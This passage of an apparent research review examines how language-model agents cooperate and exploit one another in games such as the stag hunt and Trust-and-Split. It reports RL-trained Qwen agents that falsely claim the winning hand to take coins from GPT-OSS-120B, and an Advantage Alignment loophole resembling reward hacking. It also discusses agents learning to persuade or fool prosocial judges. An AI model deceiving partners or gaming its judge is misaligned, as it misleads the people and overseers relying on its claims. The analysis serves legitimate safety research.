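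The prompt also had a large effect, even without a liar. When each agent could see only its two neighbours' words and the prompt told them so, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When El Mir and colleagues hid the same messages without telling the agents, all four hunted stag in every round. They conclude that the agents became worried about players they couldn't hear. But the first prompt also asked the agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The second prompt left out that question and the number of players, so some of the effect may come from a leading question.

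El Mir and colleagues call the persistent cooperators' losses an "alignment tax" and suggest that training models to be prosocial may make them exploitable. Their experiment can't establish this, as they acknowledge, because the models also differ in size, training data and how they follow instructions. Hunting stag with a known liar may reflect poor reasoning rather than kindness, since it can't help the other players either. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by training two copies of one model, one with a prosocial reward and one without, and having each play against the same liar.

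### Reputation, contracts and a real shop

Players can limit their losses if the game lets them refuse to cooperate with one player and still cooperate with everyone else. The stag hunt doesn't allow this, because one defector ruins the hunt for the whole group. The donation game does allow it, and Zhu and colleagues used that game to test how well public messages protect cooperators.

In the first test, one agent always defected and posted no messages. The other agents cooperated with it less and less as reports of its behaviour accumulated. In the next test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than this pair, because they compared the messages with their own experience and discounted the false ones.

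In another version, donors could also report on their own conduct and lie to improve their reputations. The stronger reasoning models mostly stayed cooperative and honest. Some weaker models defected and claimed to have cooperated, but this lowered their own payoffs in the long run. Lying about one's own behaviour is less useful when the other player can publicly contradict the lie, but a judge that reads only the agent's justification would not see the contradiction.

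Binding agreements also offer protection, because a player who breaks a promise is penalized. In the tests by Tewolde and colleagues, contracts brought average payoffs closest to full cooperation. But a contract enforces its terms even when they are bad for one side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", earned only 0.56 under contracts, compared with the average of 0.80.

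Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually moved to whichever models earned the most. In the unchanged games, this shift drove out the more cooperative models, including GPT-4o, and lowered everyone's payoffs. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the same shift raised average payoffs to at least 0.99, almost the level of full cooperation. So pressure to earn more doesn't always favour defectors. But only the mix of models changed in these simulations, and no opponent learned to exploit a particular partner, as one trained by reinforcement learning can.

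In 2025, Anthropic described Project Vend, an experiment outside the laboratory in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away. Customers could often get a better deal just by asking. The shop lost money, and Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant customers' requests. This was a single trial of a model that is now old, and its pricing mistakes also contributed to the losses, so it can't show how much the shop lost through generosity.

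## Opponents trained by reinforcement learning to exploit a language-model player

The liar in the stag hunt followed a fixed script, and the models that profited from Llama in the Diner's Dilemma hadn't trained against Llama. An opponent that learns is more dangerous, because it can play the same partner thousands of times and keep whatever earns it more points. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, by Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, tests such opponents in a bargaining game with messages. The agent's reward was its own payoff and there was no judge, so the study applies to prosocial judges only by analogy.

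### How Trust-and-Split works

In Trust-and-Split, two players, Alice and Bob, divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. A round goes as follows:

1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1. A player sees only its own hand, so at first it doesn't know what the coins are worth to it.
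2. The players send one message each, in turn. They take turns going first from round to round.
3. Both players propose, at the same time, how many coins to keep.
4. A program divides the coins and works out the points.
5. Both players see the hands and proposals before the next round starts.

If the two proposals add up to ten coins or fewer, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise the program divides the coins in proportion to the proposals. If Alice asks for $p_A$ coins and Bob for $p_B$, Alice receives

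$$x_A = \frac{10\,p_A}{\max(10,\; p_A + p_B)}$$

Suppose Alice has paper and Bob has rock. Paper beats rock, so a coin is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob. If Alice asks for 10 coins and Bob asks for 5, the claims add up to 15. Alice gets two-thirds of the coins, worth about 67 points, and Bob gets a third, worth about 3. The table shows some simpler cases.

| Alice asks for | Bob asks for | Alice's points | Bob's points | Total |
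|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

When Bob asks for everything, he gains 5 points and Alice loses 50. Each player has the winning hand about half the time, so two players earn an average of 50 points each per round if they always give the coins to whoever values them more, and 27.5 each if they always ask for everything.

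The second and third rows would mislead a prosocial judge that saw only how the coins were divided and gave its highest score to an equal split. Two greedy players end up with five coins each, the same result as if they had agreed to share equally, while the cooperative arrangement leaves one player with nothing in any given round. The judge would therefore reward the greedy outcome and penalise the cooperative one.

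### Training on payoff alone

Piche and colleagues first trained models with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each player only for its own points. One model played both sides. The algorithm scored each move by comparing the points that followed it with the average in other games dealt the same hands, so that lucky hands wouldn't be mistaken for good play.

They ran this training on models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in three games: Trust-and-Split, a version with several kinds of item and no messages, and the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, they called the moves A and B and left out the game's name to make the models less likely to recognise it.

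Every model family became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started more cooperative than pure defectors and drifted towards defection. In the two bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players would, then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. In the game without messages, agents learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, including items the other player valued more.

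Researchers have known since the 1990s that simple learning programs tend to end up defecting against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Training language models on payoff removed the habits that might have made them behave differently, which they had learned from human text and from training as helpful assistants.

A designer could respond by rewarding each player for the sum of both players' points. In Trust-and-Split, this produced near-perfect cooperators, which earned 49.9 points a round with each other. But against the greedy agents, the cooperators earned 17.5 and the greedy agents earned 50.6, slightly more than cooperators earn with each other.

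The cooperators' reward explains why they didn't retaliate. Under the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperating with a partner who always defects gives the pair 5 points in total (0 for the cooperator and 5 for the defector), while defecting gives them 2. A player rewarded for the pair's total should therefore keep cooperating, no matter how often its partner defects.

Greed alone probably doesn't fully explain the cooperators' losses. A cooperator that always knew who had the winning hand would earn 50 points when it had that hand and 0 when it didn't, for an average of 25. The trained cooperators earned only 17.5, so they must have given up coins in some rounds when they had the winning hand. The greedy agents' messages may have misled the cooperators, or the two kinds of agent may have learned to describe their hands differently.

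El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt couldn't show whether prosocial training makes models exploitable. This comparison comes closer, because the cooperators and the greedy agents were trained on different rewards. Kwon and colleagues also included total welfare among the four objectives they gave their judge. A judge that applied this objective without error would produce the same reward as the sum of the points, and might well train the same easily exploited cooperators.

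### A small model against a larger one

The greedy agents had only learned to play against themselves. Piche and colleagues next trained Qwen-2.5-7B against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with many times more parameters. GPT-OSS-120B ran at low reasoning effort with frozen weights, so it couldn't learn from one game to the next. In all three training runs, Qwen began to exploit it after about 50 training steps of 64 games each, or roughly 3,200 games.

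A run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, gave a similar result after about 150 steps, with Qwen's points rising as GPT-5 nano's fell. Using GPT-5 nano cost about $300, so there was only one such run, and the slower start may be due to chance. The run took about 56 hours on a single graphics processor, so many people outside the large companies could train an agent against a particular commercial model.

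In some games, Qwen misstated which hand beats which, claimed that it had the winning hand, and asked for a division in its own favour. Both opponents accepted claims of this kind, although they needed no private information to spot the error, since the rules of rock, paper, scissors are common knowledge. In the game printed in the study, GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and didn't consider that its partner might be deceiving it. More reasoning effort might have helped, but the study tested GPT-OSS-120B only at the low setting.

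These games are examples, so they don't show how much of Qwen's gain came from false claims and how much from asking for more coins. The opponents saw the hands and proposals after every round, so they could have stopped trusting Qwen within the same game. The widening gap in points suggests they didn't do so often enough.

### Why the greedy agents told the truth to each other

In self-play, the greedy agents described their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins anyway. The learner made false claims when it faced a model that believed them. The rules of the game may explain this difference. The table shows what a learner with the losing hand gets if it asks for all ten coins.

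| Partner | Learner's claim about who has the winning hand | Learner's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks for all ten coins | true | 5 | 50 |
| Always asks for all ten coins | false | 5 | 50 |
| Gives the coins to whoever seems to value them more | true | 5 | 50 |
| Gives the coins to whoever seems to value them more | false | 10 | 0 |

A greedy partner ignores the message, so lying to it earns nothing extra and training doesn't reinforce lying. The agents' honesty in self-play was probably left over from earlier training. When a partner believes the message, a lie earns the learner 5 more points and the partner loses 50. A designer who tested the agents only against each other would see honest messages and could wrongly conclude that the agents would be honest with anyone.

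No independent group appears to have repeated the Trust-and-Split experiments as of October 2026. The closest to a replication is *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which studied language models that bargain when one side knows more than the other. Training either the buyer or the seller on its own gain made it a stronger but less honest bargainer, even without a specific reward for deception. Among the models tested, the better bargainers also tended to be more deceptive. The study found the opposite of the standard prediction that the better-informed side will take most of the gains from a deal, which suggests that the less-informed side was not as helpless as the theory assumes.

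A learned exploit may not work on new partners. In He and colleagues' hidden-role games, the hidden players' gains didn't carry over to a new opponent. By contrast, the 30-billion-parameter negotiator in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* still extracted more of the gains from a deal against stronger partners that it hadn't trained against. It also remained effective against partners with hostile personas, where general-purpose reasoning models often did badly. Persuasion in a negotiation may transfer more easily than tricks that depend on one model's weaknesses, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

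### Advantage Alignment

A player that always cooperates is easy to exploit, and two greedy players waste almost half the available points. Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate with cooperators and withdraw from everyone else, so they adapted a training method from opponent shaping.

In ordinary training, each player treats the other as a fixed part of the game. An agent trained by opponent shaping accounts for how its own behaviour affects what the other player learns. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, an early method called LOLA did this by giving the agent an explicit model of its opponent. Agents trained with LOLA learned to copy the opponent's last move in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the method can't be used for large language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters.

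Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a method that takes less computation. They assume that the opponent tries to get as many points as possible and chooses a move more often the more points it expects from it. If the agent responds generously whenever the opponent does something helpful, helpful moves become more valuable to the opponent, so it should make them more often.

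The mathematics uses a quantity called the advantage. $A^1_t$ is how much better the agent expects to do after the moves in round $t$ than it would on average from that position, and $A^2_t$ is the same for the opponent. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to $A^1_t$. To influence the opponent, the agent also needs a term that says how its own weights $\theta_1$ affect the value of the opponent's moves:

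$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k A^1_k\,\nabla_{\theta_1} Q^2_k\Big]$$

$Q^2_k$ is the number of points the opponent can expect after its move in round $k$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the term. The factor $A^1_k$ means that the agent tries to raise the value of opponent moves that were good for the agent, and to lower the value of those that were bad for it. The agent can affect $Q^2_k$ only through what it does in later rounds. Collecting everything that concerns the agent's own move in round $t$ gives the credit for that move:

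$$C_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

The sum is positive if the game has gone well for the agent so far and negative if it has gone badly. The second term therefore has four cases.

| Game so far, for the agent | Effect of the current moves on the opponent | Second term makes the agent's move |
|---|---|---|
| good | helps | more likely |
| good | harms | less likely |
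| bad | helps | less likely |
| bad | harms | more likely |

This is reciprocity, and it comes from multiplying two numbers. Nothing in the formula mentions fairness or promises.

In a constructed example, the second term determines whether the agent learns to concede. Training in Trust-and-Split used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.96$, and divided all points by 100. Suppose the agent has the losing hand and gives all the coins to a player who asks for them all. The agent loses 5 points and the other player gains 50. If we ignore later rounds, $A^1_t$ is −0.05 and $A^2_t$ is 0.5. Ordinary training would make the concession slightly less likely. If the sum over past rounds is 0.5, the credit becomes $-0.05 + 1.92 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.43$, and the agent learns to concede. If the sum is −0.5, the credit is −0.53, and it learns to refuse.

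Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term is zero when both players are at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so the method doesn't help two players who have settled on defection learn to cooperate. In the language-model experiments, half the training opponents were therefore earlier versions of the agent, which kept the opponents varied. This variety wasn't enough by itself, because the agents didn't learn to cooperate when Piche and colleagues kept the old opponents but set $\beta$ to zero.

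### How well reciprocity protected the agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents learned to copy the opponent's last move. They cooperated with each other and lost to a defector mainly in the first round. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator (rewarded for the sum) | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
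| Cooperator (rewarded for the sum) | Greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent | Advantage Alignment agent | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent | Greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6 with each other, or 83% of the maximum. Against greedy agents they earned 26.2, only slightly less than the 27.5 that two greedy players would each get. The greedy agents' extra 2.5 points a round equal one full concession of ten coins every two games.

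Retaliation works well in this game because it costs a player far more points than the player can gain by being greedy. A player with the losing hand can gain at most 10 points by taking the coins. If its partner retaliates by asking for all ten coins the next time the player has the winning hand, the player gets 50 points in that round instead of 100, which cancels out the gain from five successful lies. A player with the winning hand is supposed to ask for everything, so its partner can detect greed only in rounds when the player has the losing hand. The partner can be sure only because the hands become public afterwards.

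In the hardest test, Piche and colleagues repeated the GPT-OSS-120B experiment with a different target, training a new agent on its own payoff against frozen Advantage Alignment agents. The new agent couldn't exploit them and learned to cooperate, because cooperation gave it the highest payoff. The same selfish reward had produced an exploiter when the partner was easy to fool. Of the agents from eight training runs, the test used only the six that had learned to cooperate, so it shows how robust the method is when training succeeds.

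The other two runs ended in greedy play. Piche and colleagues trace this to a growing mismatch between the probabilities used to generate the agents' text and those used to train on it. They say the mismatch gradually corrupted the agents' language and made them ignore the required format. Training also diverged when the researchers tried the method on Olmo 3, another open model.

The strength of the extra term, $\beta$, also needs careful tuning. Agents turn greedy if it is too small, and can find a loophole that resembles reward hacking if it is too large. The product in the formula is positive when the game has gone badly for the agent and the current move harms the opponent, so an agent can earn credit by doing badly itself and harming the other player, which is the opposite of the method's purpose.

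Reciprocity also doesn't guarantee fairness. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with cooperative partners in both the prisoner's dilemma and Trust-and-Split. So did small networks that Duque and colleagues trained the same way on a simpler game, in which players collect coloured coins on a grid. But the agents' reward is still their own payoff, which doesn't require them to be kind to a partner who can't or won't retaliate.

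The experiments with language models had only two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to larger groups by adding up the second term over all the other players. Each of those terms contains the same sum of the agent's own past advantages, regardless of which player caused them. If one of an agent's four partners defects, the sum can turn negative, and the formula then gives credit for moves that harm the other three as well. An agent might still learn to single out the defector in games that allow it, though the formula doesn't directly reward this.

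Other researchers are trying to get reciprocity without changing the reward. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), the agent builds a model of its opponent and uses it to decide whether to keep cooperating.

### Opponents that exploit a partner's learning

Qwen's opponents were frozen, but if the partner is also learning, an agent can try to influence what it learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One copy was an ordinary learner that updated its weights after every 20-round episode to earn more points. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its reward was its total points from all five. It also saw a running count of past outcomes. The shaper could therefore learn to give up points early if that changed its partner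 in a way that earned it more points overall.

| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two standard learners ended up defecting against each other. The shaper defected while getting its partner to cooperate almost all the time. It cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and finally reduced its cooperation again. It took longer to cut back against partners that started out less cooperative. Giving an ordinary learner extra information about past moves didn't produce the same effect.

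The partner was trained only on its own payoff, yet it earned 0.10 points a round when it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. Selfish training therefore doesn't reliably protect a player from exploitation. But the partner was a small model that saw only the previous round, and a more capable one might have noticed it was being exploited.

The same method can help both sides. In the stag hunt, 90% of the runs with two ordinary learners settled on hunting hare, while a shaper led its partner to hunt stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, only a bonus for mutual cooperation was needed for the shaper to lead its partner to cooperate. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs worked less well because, according to Garcia Segura and colleagues, it moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. This matches what happened to the sum-rewarded cooperators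 in Trust-and-Split.

The players in these experiments answered with a single symbol and couldn't send messages, so the experiments didn't test persuasion. The results might matter for judges that developers keep retraining on an agent's latest episodes, because the agent's behaviour would then affect how the judge changes. An agent can't change a frozen judge in this way, but it can still learn the judge's weaknesses.

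### From a trusting player to a persuadable judge

Qwen learned to say things that a frozen language model accepted and that increased Qwen's reward. An agent trained against a prosocial judge could learn to do the same, and agents trained on mathematics did learn to persuade their judges. But this comparison is an inference, because the rewards differ. Qwen gained points when its false claims led the other player to give up coins, whereas an agent facing a judge gains from a false claim only if the claim raises its score.

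A judge might do better than GPT-OSS-120B did. A player has to choose its own move as well as check its partner's claims, while a judge only has to check claims and can be prompted to compare each one with the rules. A judge can also read the record after the hands have become public. But GPT-OSS-120B accepted a false statement about rock, paper, scissors even though it had its own points at stake, and a judge loses nothing when an agent fools it.

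A judge can't directly use the defence that worked for players. Advantage Alignment agents protect themselves by making greed unprofitable in later rounds, but a judge makes no moves in the game and usually scores each episode without any memory of the last. It could do something similar within a ten-round game by checking each claim once the hands are public and giving less weight to later claims from a player that has lied. This wouldn't help in a negotiation that ends after one deal, or when an agent claims a need that nobody can check.

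Trust-and-Split would be a convenient game for testing a prosocial judge directly. An experimenter could add a judge's score to the payoff reward and leave everything else unchanged. The program has access to both hands, so the experimenter could use it to identify false claims and compute each player's earnings. The judge would also need to see what the coins were worth to each player.
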